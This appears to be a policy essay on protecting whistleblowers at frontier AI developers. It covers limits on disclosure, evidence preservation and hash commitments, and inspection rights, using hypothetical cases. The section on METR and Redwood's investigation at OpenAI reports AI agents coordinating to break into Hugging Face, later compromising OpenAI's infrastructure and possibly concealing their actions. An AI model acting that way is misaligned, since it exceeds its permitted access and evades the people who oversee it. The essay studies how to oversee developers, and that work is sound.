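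Courts also judge disclosures in hindsight, when it is clear which pages proved the case and the rest look unnecessary. The EU test partly allows for this, since it depends on what the reporter had reasonable grounds to believe at the time. But a judge still decides what was reasonable, and may expect more foresight than a worried employee had. HHS faced a similar choice over how sure whistleblowers must be that wrongdoing had occurred. According to Bricker, some commenters wanted a reasonableness standard, but HHS chose good faith. Lawmakers could apply the good-faith test to the amount disclosed, so that an honest reporter who took too much would keep their protection.

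Uncertainty about the law can deter people from reporting at all. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016) made this point about a public policy exception that American judges had developed. Most would-be whistleblowers had never heard of it, and they would probably have had to pay a lawyer to find out whether it applied. Wilson and colleagues quote similar worries from an anonymous survey of AI employees. In one answer, an employee said that using government channels would have breached their confidentiality agreements. In another, an employee said that an anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, though they would have preferred a more structured channel. A few quotations can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that a strict limit on disclosure could backfire, because an employee who is afraid of giving an official too much might send the same file to a newspaper.

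A good-faith safe harbour would meet most of these objections. It would protect reporters who honestly believed that the material helped to show a violation or a serious danger, and who gave it in confidence to an approved recipient, even if they disclosed more than necessary. Lawmakers could build it largely from existing rules. The health-privacy provision already protects good-faith disclosures to listed recipients, and the trade secret immunity requires disclosures to be made in confidence. LawAI adds that if companies worry about their secrets, the law could protect only those who report to a designated office that can handle the material securely.

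*Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017) proposed the same basic approach, in which people would disclose secrets under seal to a trusted intermediary. According to the article, Congress based the 2016 immunity on an earlier draft.

The safe harbour relies on controlling where the material goes, and tolerates some unnecessary disclosure. This is sensible for ordinary documents, because forty unnecessary pages do little harm in a secure office. HHS also considered access when it proposed its minimum-necessary rule. According to Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, one factor in judging whether a limit was reasonable was how many more people would gain access to the information.

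*Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) points out that firms can use trade secret law to stop journalists and watchdogs from finding out about dangerous or wrongful conduct. A safe harbour lets an official investigate such conduct without publishing the secret, although companies may object to any exception that lets their secrets out. There is a precedent in American rules on hazardous chemicals. Wilson and colleagues explain that employers must share trade secrets with people who investigate accidents or audit compliance, but can ask them for a confidentiality agreement. They also say that few whistleblowers have revealed trade secrets to a company's detriment, and that in those cases the secrets were part of the wrongdoing. This is mildly reassuring, but few of those whistleblowers had access to anything as dangerous as model weights.

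The safe harbour depends on the approved recipient's security, and it weakens reporters' incentive to hold back because they face no penalty for disclosing too much. Recipients can discourage over-disclosure by first asking for a description and pointers to the evidence, and by refusing attachments until an official has read both. These measures aren't enough for weights, because a single honest mistake could be irreversible. Lawmakers should therefore exclude weights from the safe harbour and let reporters say where the weights are instead.

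### When the description gives away the secret

The researcher in Case C wants to warn about a training method that makes models better at breaking into computers. A description, the first row of the table, is normally the safest thing to disclose, but here it could do as much damage as the code.

The researcher can limit what the report discloses by describing what the method does without explaining how it works. An official can understand the danger from a statement that a model trained in a new way succeeds at far more break-ins than the same model without that training. Pointers to the two sets of test results would let an investigator confirm the statement. The report would still reveal that such a method exists, which gives a rival a reason to look for it, but this is much less than revealing the method itself.

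The researcher's other claim, that a small team could afford the method, is harder to separate from the details of the method. Checking it requires knowing roughly what the method involves, including the data, computing power and skill it takes. Officials need that check to tell whether the danger is confined to a few large companies or whether thousands of people could soon exploit it, which affects how urgently they should respond. Any information detailed enough to judge this claim may also be detailed enough to misuse.

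The researcher's legal position is also weak. If the method is lawful, the American immunity does not apply, and the EU protection requires a breach or a reasonable suspicion of one. A safe harbour that covered dangers arising from lawful conduct would protect the researcher, but an expert would still have to learn the secret to judge it, and could then use it or tell a friend. Cutting the report down further would not remove that risk. A better option is to limit who learns the method and where, for instance by having one vetted expert examine it inside the company, where staff already know it.

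## Preserving evidence inside the company

An expert can examine evidence inside the company only if it is still there and unaltered. Someone reporting a concern cannot count on this, because evidence can be lost even when nobody means to destroy it. In the New York Times's copyright suit, OpenAI engineers erased data that the newspaper's side had gathered, apparently by accident. Leaving evidence in place is safe only if the company has a duty to keep it and outsiders can detect changes.

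### When the duty to keep records begins

A litigation hold is a company's internal instruction to stop deleting records that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve records begins when the company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone sues. The company's lawyers then tell the relevant staff to keep their files and arrange for automatic deletion to be turned off. If the company loses irreplaceable electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, a judge can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the lost records were damaging, require a finding that the company meant to keep them from the other side.

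A confidential report to an official does not start the company's duty to preserve evidence, because the company doesn't know about it. An internal complaint may start the duty if a reasonable company would expect a lawsuit or an inquiry to follow. If the evaluator in Case A told the legal department that a published score was false, the company would struggle to claim later that it hadn't foreseen either one. But the evaluator would have to alert the company in order to trigger the duty this way.

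Destroying records to obstruct a federal matter is a crime even if no legal hold is in place. Section 1519 of Title 18 of the United States Code, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record and intended to impede, obstruct or influence an "actual or contemplated investigation" of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction.

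A manager can therefore commit this offence before anyone has reported anything or an investigation has opened. The offence depends on the manager's intention, so a confidential report doesn't by itself change whether deleting evidence is a crime. The manager in Case A commits a crime by deleting the message thread to keep it from an agency that might ask about it. It probably isn't a crime if the company's software deletes the thread after 90 days under an ordinary schedule, even though the evidence is still lost. The offence also requires a matter that a federal agency has authority over, which may be hard to identify in Case C, where the training method is dangerous but possibly lawful.

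Laws written for frontier developers impose only narrow duties to retain records. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets a developer redact parts of the safety documents it must publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. The developer must then keep the unredacted information for five years. This duty begins when the developer redacts a document, and an employee's report has no effect on it.

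In Case A, this retention rule would preserve the wrong number. The published safety document and its unredacted copy both give the lower score. The run log and the message thread were never part of the document, so the company could delete both without breaking the rule.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for employees who assess or manage serious risks. The company must update the reporter every month, but the law does not require it to preserve the records that the report concerns. The law's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, do not cover failing to keep unredacted information, but they do cover failing to follow the company's own published safety framework. A developer that promised in its framework to keep its evaluation records could therefore be fined for deleting them.

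New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same retention rule. Developers who redact a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, which compares the two states' laws. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version signed in December 2025 required more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a duty to keep documentation of the safety protocol for five years and show state officials unredacted versions. Large developers would also have had to commission a yearly independent audit and keep its summary for the life of the model plus five years. Even these duties concerned protocols and audits, and would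 not clearly have covered a run log.

The final act does require companies to tell the state about some dangers. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless the regulator agrees to another schedule, Davis Polk notes. An employee's confidential report triggers neither deadline, because the first depends on the company's own determination and the second follows a set schedule.

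The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, including their evaluation results, and keep it up to date for regulators who ask. Updated versions can omit earlier results. The voluntary code of practice under the Act partly fills this gap, because developers who sign it promise to keep earlier versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. Again, an employee's report does not affect these obligations.

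So a confidential report to an official triggers none of these duties. Either the official has to contact the company, or the law has to require the company to keep the relevant records all along.

### The rule for American stockbrokers

American securities firms already have a duty of this kind. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or themselves) to keep specified business records for fixed periods, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing. They must keep communications for three years, according to SIFMA (2025), the industry's trade association.

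In 1997, the SEC added an electronic part to the rule, requiring firms to store records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. It had optical disks in mind but later accepted software that blocks overwriting. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) lets a firm instead keep records in its ordinary business system if the system maintains a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it, and must allow the firm to re-create the original.

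The SEC made this change because many firms were running a second storage system solely to satisfy the rule. The locked copies in that system were snapshots that were hard to search, and SEC staff seldom asked for them unless they suspected alteration. Some trade groups wanted a looser standard requiring only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because it wanted a standard that someone could test by asking a firm for the original of a record that has since changed. An AI regulator could run the same test by picking some evaluation runs and asking for each score as the system first recorded it.

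The audit trail applies only to final records that the SEC's rules already require, not to drafts. An AI law with the same limit would miss much of the evidence in Case A, where the misconduct happened between the test and the final document. To cover that evidence, the law would have to list the run logs, each version of the safety document sent to a manager for approval, and the messages about whether to release the model.

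Rule 17a-4 also deals with firms that refuse to hand over their records or have collapsed. Before the 2022 amendments, a broker-dealer that stored records electronically had to engage an outsider with access to them, who signed an undertaking, a formal promise to help regulators reach the records and to download them if the firm failed to. Firms complained that this access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". Others told the SEC that independent access to the records gave firms a reason to cooperate. The SEC proposed replacing the outsider with a senior officer of the firm, but ultimately let each firm choose between the two. An officer who signs may name up to two deputies and three technical specialists, but remains responsible for keeping the promise.

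The choice is harder for a frontier developer. An executive who signs the undertaking adds little risk of a leak, but may have approved the false score or report to someone who did. An outside custodian is more independent, but gives thieves another place to attack. For hazardous test results, the executive is probably the better choice, provided that an outsider holds hashes of the evidence (explained below), which expose tampering but would be useless to a thief.

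Experience with Rule 17a-4 also shows that a retention duty can fail when staff send business messages outside the systems their firm keeps records of, such as texts on a personal phone. Even secure storage can't preserve messages that never enter it. According to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*, the SEC has imposed more than $2.2 billion in penalties in cases over these "off-channel" communications.

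Companies that store records for broker-dealers must file an undertaking of their own. SIFMA wants the SEC to abolish this requirement and says some cloud providers refuse to give the undertaking. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* reports that SIFMA also says the SEC has "rarely – if ever" invoked it. SIFMA's members would save money if the SEC abolished it, and the undertaking may still encourage cooperation even if regulators seldom use it.

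The SEC is now considering lighter recordkeeping rules. *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (ThinkAdvisor, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency planned to propose clarifying or removing the test for which communications broker-dealers must keep. *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reports that in late November the agency told the White House it might soon propose reducing the burden on investment advisers. Lawmakers who borrow from Rule 17a-4 should expect the same dispute over which messages count, and would do better to name the records they want than to use a general phrase.

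### Detecting changes with hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. One widely used function, SHA-256, always produces 32 bytes. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. A hash commitment uses these properties to show later that a record is unchanged, without revealing the record to whoever holds the hash. It works as follows:

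1. When someone creates a record, the company's logging software generates a salt, which is 32 bytes of random data used for that record alone.
2. The software joins the salt to the record and hashes the two together. In symbols, c = H(s ‖ r), where r is the record, s the salt, H the hash function and c the resulting hash.
3. The software sends only c to a third party, such as an auditor, who stores it with the time it arrived. The company keeps the record and the salt.
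4. Later, an investigator gets the record and the salt from the company, hashes them again and compares the result with c.

If the two hashes match, the record is the same as it was when the third party received c. If they differ, someone has changed the record or the salt.

The salt stops the third party from guessing the record. If the record were only a test score from 0.0 to 100.0, there would be 1,001 possible scores, and anyone holding an unsalted hash could quickly hash them all and see which one matched. With the salt, they would also have to guess one of 2²⁵⁶ random values, which no computer could do. The company has to keep the salt as carefully as the record, because nobody can check the record against the hash without it.

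A large developer's systems may write millions of log entries, so sending a separate hash for each would be clumsy. A Merkle tree combines these hashes into one. In a log of four entries, the software hashes each entry with its salt to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes h₁ and h₂ together to get h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ together to get h₃₄. Hashing h₁₂ and h₃₄ together gives the root, the only value the third party needs. To prove that entry 3 was in the log, the company gives the investigator that entry, its salt, h₄ and h₁₂. The investigator computes h₃, hashes it with h₄ to get h₃₄, hashes h₁₂ with that, and checks that the result equals the root.

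The saving grows with the size of the log. Pairing reduces a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries to 524,288 hashes after the first round and to a single root after 20 rounds. To prove that one entry was present, the company supplies the entry, its salt, its position and one neighbouring hash from each round. At 32 bytes each, the 20 hashes total 640 bytes. Without the tree, the third party would have to store all 1,048,576 hashes, about 34 megabytes. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. The investigator learns nothing about the other 1,048,575 entries, some of which may contain hazardous answers or trade secrets.

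Because the log keeps growing, the software should send a new root often, perhaps every hour. Someone could alter a new entry before the next root goes out, and the hashes would not show it. A similar short proof can show that each new tree still contains every earlier entry, unchanged and in the same order. Public logs of website security certificates already use this method.

The company should hash records as part of routine logging, without involving the reporter. An employee who hashed one file and sent the hash outside would single out that file, could break company rules, and couldn't ensure that the company kept an exact copy to compare. Software that hashes every entry doesn't single anyone out, and it hashes each record when it is created, usually before anyone has a motive to change it.

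Hashes have limits that matter in Case A. They can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the manager had persuaded a colleague to log the lower score from the start, the tree would preserve the false score. They also can't show that the log is complete, since a test run on an unlogged machine or a spoken instruction would never enter the tree. The company can reduce this gap by having its systems automatically number each run and log its start, so that a run without a result stands out. A hash can show that a record is missing but can't restore it, so hashing is useful only alongside a duty to keep the records.

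In Case B, the record to preserve is the model itself. A hash of its weights is still only 32 bytes, and nobody can run the model from it. If the company had deposited a hash of the version that the engineer suspects of hidden behaviour, an inspector could later confirm that the company had handed over that version and not a retrained one. The company would still have to keep the old weights, which means storing terabytes of data and guarding a potentially dangerous model after it has stopped being useful.

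### Preservation notices that expose the reporter

Without a standing duty to preserve evidence, an official who wants to save it has to send the company a preservation notice, a letter telling it to keep certain records. Suppose the notice in Case A repeats the evaluator's pointers, including the name of the message thread. If the thread has four members, the manager who asked for the lower score can infer that one of the other three probably talked. A notice precise enough to protect the evidence can also identify the person who pointed to it, which is called the tip-off problem. The notice may also prompt the manager to delete the thread before the company's lawyers act, despite the risk of prison.

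To limit who sees the notice, the official could send it to the company's chief lawyer and ask for a silent hold, since many corporate email and messaging systems let administrators suspend deletion without telling users. Only a few lawyers and administrators would then learn which thread was of interest. This is quick and takes little effort, but the reporter has to rely on people who work for the company, one of whom may have approved the published document.

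A broad notice hides the thread among many others. The official could ask the company to keep all evaluation records and release discussions for every model it had released in the past year. If 200 people took part in those discussions, the manager would have far more possible reporters to consider, but could narrow the list by remembering who objected in a meeting or noticing that the letter came a week after someone resigned. A broad notice is also more burdensome, since the company must suspend deletion for 200 people and its lawyers may contest the demand as excessive. It still reveals that somebody is investigating. An agency could avoid that by sending every frontier developer the same notice whenever that developer released a major model, so that no letter would suggest a tip.

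Routine retention makes most notices unnecessary, because the company already has to keep the records. It costs money even when nothing is wrong. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025), a summary of an SEC notice, gives an average of 254 hours a year for each of about 3,298 broker-dealers, or a little over six weeks of one person's work. This is only a rough guide for a frontier developer, which keeps different records and probably far more data. Staff who know that every message will be kept for years may also move sensitive conversations to phone calls, as some brokers moved theirs to private texts.

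The more serious drawback is the risk of a leak, because an archive of every safety evaluation would keep hazardous questions and answers in one place for years. The company can reduce this risk by splitting the record. The ordinary archive would hold the run number, date, score and history of changes, a more tightly guarded store would hold the questions and answers, and a hash would link the two. Most inquiries into a changed score would require only the ordinary archive.

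Routine retention is worthwhile despite this drawback for records that lawmakers can list in advance, because it protects the evidence without drawing attention to anyone. In Case A, an official could ask for the scores behind all the company's published safety documents as part of a regular review. The archive would show the higher score with its original time stamp, and the published document would show the lower one. The official could then cite the mismatch when demanding the messages about that document, without mentioning an employee's report.

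## Letting an inspector go to the evidence

The records a company keeps are of little use if no outsider can examine them. An inspection right is a legal power that lets an official examine evidence where it is, choose what to look at and question staff, with a penalty for a company that refuses. It targets the access premise, because the reporter can tell the official where to look and neither of them has to remove a model or a file from the building.

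Companies also admit outsiders, or send them material, on weaker terms. The arrangements differ mainly in who controls what the outsider sees.

| Arrangement | Who decides what the outsider sees | Where the evidence goes | How the company can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection right | The official, within limits set by law | Most of it stays in place, though the official may take copies or samples | It can sometimes insist on a warrant, but must then comply |
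| Document request | The official describes the records and the company finds them | Copies go to the agency | It can challenge the request in court |
| Audit | The auditor, who checks the company against a set standard | Most of it stays in place, and the findings go into a report | It can pick another auditor, or refuse altogether unless a law or contract requires an audit |
| Voluntary evaluation | The company and the evaluator, by agreement | That depends on the agreement | It can decline |

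Most outside scrutiny of frontier models has been voluntary. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published.

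An audit needs a standard to check against. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. A compliance review could catch the false score in Case A if the framework required accurate reporting. It would probably miss the hidden behaviour in Case B, because no framework lists a problem that nobody has found yet, but an inspector with a tip can still look for it.

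### From a report to a finding

In Case A, an official who has received the evaluator's description and pointers starts with triage, deciding which reports to pursue and how fast. The official can confirm part of the story by reading the published document, which doesn't alert the company. The official then considers how much harm the model could do, how easily someone could delete the evidence, and whether the agency has authority over the matter. The official can wait for a routine visit if the records are secure and the release is months away, but waiting is harder to defend if the model is already on sale.

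To avoid exposing the evaluator, the inspector starts with a routine request for all the past year's scores and asks for the messages only after finding the mismatch.

Routine visits also hide the source of a tip. Suppose an agency makes 12 routine visits a year to frontier developers and three more because of tips, and all 15 look the same to the companies. A manager whose company is visited can infer only a 20% chance (3 in 15) that somebody talked. With 27 routine visits the chance would fall to 10%, and with none it would be 100%. The chance would be higher than these figures suggest if the visit came a week after an argument about the score.

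The inspector then asks the managers to explain the mismatch, since they may have been correcting a grading error. The inspector's written findings need to include the two scores, the dates and the names of those who approved the change. The hazardous questions and answers can stay in the company's storage.

Finally, the agency tells the reporter what it found, because a reporter who hears nothing has a reason to take the story to a newspaper. An evaluator who learns that the scores matched may also be able to point out that the inspector looked at a later run.

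### Inspections that workers can start

Section 8(f) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets American workers request an inspection if they believe that a breach of a safety standard threatens physical harm, or that a danger is imminent. They must send the Labor Department a signed letter setting out their grounds "with reasonable particularity", but the section does not require supporting documents. If the department sees reasonable grounds to believe them, it must inspect as soon as practicable. Otherwise, it must tell them in writing that it does not.

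The inspector can question workers in private, and anyone who warns the employer of the visit without authority commits an offence. The employer can insist on a warrant, but a judge may grant one based on a specific complaint or a neutral inspection plan, without the evidence needed for a criminal search.

The employer receives a copy of the complaint by the time of the inspection, and the department removes the workers' names only if the workers ask. Section 103(g) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, which gives miners a similar right to an immediate inspection, requires the names to be removed in every case. Neither rule would do much to protect the evaluator in Case A, because a complaint that mentions a thread with four members identifies its source almost as well as a signature. Lawmakers who borrow from these sections for AI should leave out the requirement to provide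 a copy and have the company told only what the inspector wants to examine.

The Labor Department often handles unsigned complaints by asking the employer to look into the problem. This saves an inspector a trip and is probably enough for a blocked fire exit. In Case A, contacting the employer would give the pointers to the people who changed the score.

Mining also shows how a company can defeat an inspection. In 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Federal investigators later found that the operator had routinely warned staff underground when inspectors arrived, and had recorded hazards in its internal books but left them out of the official ones. Frequent inspections had not revealed either practice. Miners knew about both, but many were afraid to speak.

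### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civil reactors in the United States, stations inspectors at the plants, normally at least two per site. Its rules require operators to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to checks on identity, security and safety. Plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to.

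A worker can take a concern, which the NRC calls an allegation, to one of these inspectors or to an NRC office. A panel of NRC staff may then send an inspector or ask the operator to investigate. Before asking the operator, the panel considers whether doing so would expose the worker. NRC staff can also look into the concern during a routine inspection and write up the result without mentioning a complaint. If the NRC has the worker's name and address, it writes to acknowledge the concern and later to explain the outcome.

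A permanent inspector solves much of the timing problem, because someone who reads plant records every day can read one more without attracting attention. This protects reporters better than a special visit does, as long as inspectors stay independent of the people they see at work. The NRC rotates inspectors between plants to preserve that independence.

Inspectors who are on site can still miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over years while the NRC had inspectors at the plant. The operator had given the agency misleading information about its own checks, and the inspectors had not followed up on visible signs of corrosion.

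### What a complaint changed at Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed that its devices could run many blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Inspectors visited its laboratory in late 2013 and found only minor problems. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company, recounts in *Bad Blood* (2018) that the inspectors saw a room of ordinary commercial analysers. The company's own devices were downstairs in a room the inspectors did not know about, and managers had told staff not to enter or leave it during the visit.

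Erika Cheung resigned from Theranos's laboratory in April 2014 after about six months there. On 19 September 2015 she emailed a complaint to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories. She described in words what she had seen of the tests' accuracy and how the laboratory handled its quality checks. She wrote under her own name, although the company's lawyers had already threatened to sue her.

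Federal inspectors arrived three days later and finished their inspection in November. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that the laboratory's failings posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". The inspectors had found, among other problems, that the company's own devices often failed quality checks and that the laboratory employed unqualified staff. Theranos threw out two years of results from those devices. In July 2016 the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Elizabeth Holmes, the founder, from running a laboratory for two years.

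Cheung's email was not the only contributor, since the Food and Drug Administration had inspected Theranos that same summer and Carreyrou's first article appeared in October, halfway through the laboratory inspection. But the case is strong evidence against the access premise. A former employee who had lost her login seventeen months earlier described what was wrong, and the inspectors found the proof in the laboratory's own records. The inspectors who visited in 2013 could not ask to see a room they had never heard of, so a pointer is useful even where inspections are routine.

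### The EU's power to examine a model

The European Commission has had enforceable powers over developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can demand the documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. It issued its first binding requests that month. A company that sends incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

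Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office may do so to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, or if the documents are insufficient to judge compliance. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The same fines apply to a refusal.

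This suits Case B well. The engineer tells the AI Office which phrase seems to set off the hidden behaviour. An expert then sends the model thousands of prompts, some with the phrase and some without, while the weights stay on the company's servers. To hide the source, the expert can mix the phrase in with many others. The company would still have to provide the right version of the model, and a hash of the original weights would help confirm that it had.

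Article 92 fits Case A less well, because running the model again would produce a new score without showing who changed the old one. The Commission would have to request the log and the messages under Article 91 and rely on the company to find them. Neither article lets officials search an office. The EU's Digital Services Act gives the Commission that power over very large online platforms, so lawmakers chose to leave it out of the AI Act. An employee can tip off the AI Office but, unlike an American miner, has no right to make it act.

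### American auditors instead of inspectors

No US law yet gives a federal inspector the right to enter a frontier developer and examine the dangers of its models. Workplace inspectors can enter, but they look for hazards to staff. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and testimony, and it has opened an industry-wide probe, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A White House executive order invites developers to share models with the government before release, but they may decline.

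In June 2026 the government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Officials had no established way to examine the model before restricting it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that they were apparently caught by surprise and fell back on powers designed for other purposes.

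Lawmakers have so far preferred private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to commission independent audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Bullock considers the provisions well designed but doubts they will work. Because developers pay the auditors and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules, Bullock argues, auditors would compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

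The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from two members of Congress, would put auditors under federal control. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would receive unredacted material, subject to reasonable security limits, and would have to report any restrictions on the work. The director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also order extra audits to verify compliance or check earlier findings. An employee's report could prompt an extra audit, and if that audit followed up an earlier finding, the developer would see little sign that anyone had reported a concern.

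The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that auditors could lose their licences for failing to remain independent and could refer violations to the attorney general. They would be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, so the threat of losing their licences would have to be their main reason to be careful.

Bullock identifies two weaknesses in the draft that matter to people who report concerns. It penalises a developer that refuses to hire an auditor or hand over records, but it may not require the developer to act on the auditor's findings. It also protects employees only if they report a violation of federal law. If the company in Case C broke no federal law, the researcher could talk to an auditor but would have no protection for doing so. According to Bullock, Trahan's office has signalled that it may be willing to fix both weaknesses.

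### What METR and Redwood could see at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows in unusual detail what outsiders can learn inside a frontier developer without a legal right to enter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of access, under which two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits.

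The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents cooperated and whether they tried to conceal what they were doing. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how well the company had investigated itself. The agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was also outside the scope.

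OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files from the board the agents had used to coordinate, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. They also could not search the company's systems, so they had to ask for data and wait for OpenAI to supply it.

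For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found by searching for the message board's name. METR then tested the larger set by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI had supplied both the board and the transcripts, so a company willing to falsify both could have beaten the test, but leaving out inconvenient transcripts would have been much harder to hide.

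OpenAI controlled publication and could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model had been trained and used. METR stated at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

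METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admitted that its investigators worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. They stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had this worry, because they would not have needed an invitation.

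METR got only part of the access it wants for a thorough investigation. The Decoder reports that METR's list includes complete transcripts and staff interviews, most of which it got, and the ability to run every model involved and search the training data, which it did not get.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei's essay calling for slower development also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. More than 200 researchers then signed an evaluators' open letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

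According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict editorial control because they feared the reports would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters described the terms in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto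 METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier. An evaluator in that tier who confirmed the true score in Case A would need Anthropic's permission to say so.

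Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. According to the evaluators' letter, however, embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

METR's position at Anthropic is the closest AI equivalent of a resident nuclear inspector. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An employee could therefore mention a run number, and METR could look up the log. Unlike the NRC's inspectors, METR is there under an agreement with the company and cannot punish a refusal or order a fix. It also cannot protect the employee from dismissal.

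OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that they get far less access than an employee. The evaluators cannot read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. METR's first project covers a single large training run. None of the four is to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, so their work would not cover a thread like the one in Case A.

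Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against rumour, but to request attestation Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard, and OpenAI may then be able to work out who said it. An employee can avoid this risk by pointing Apollo to a record that Apollo is allowed to see.

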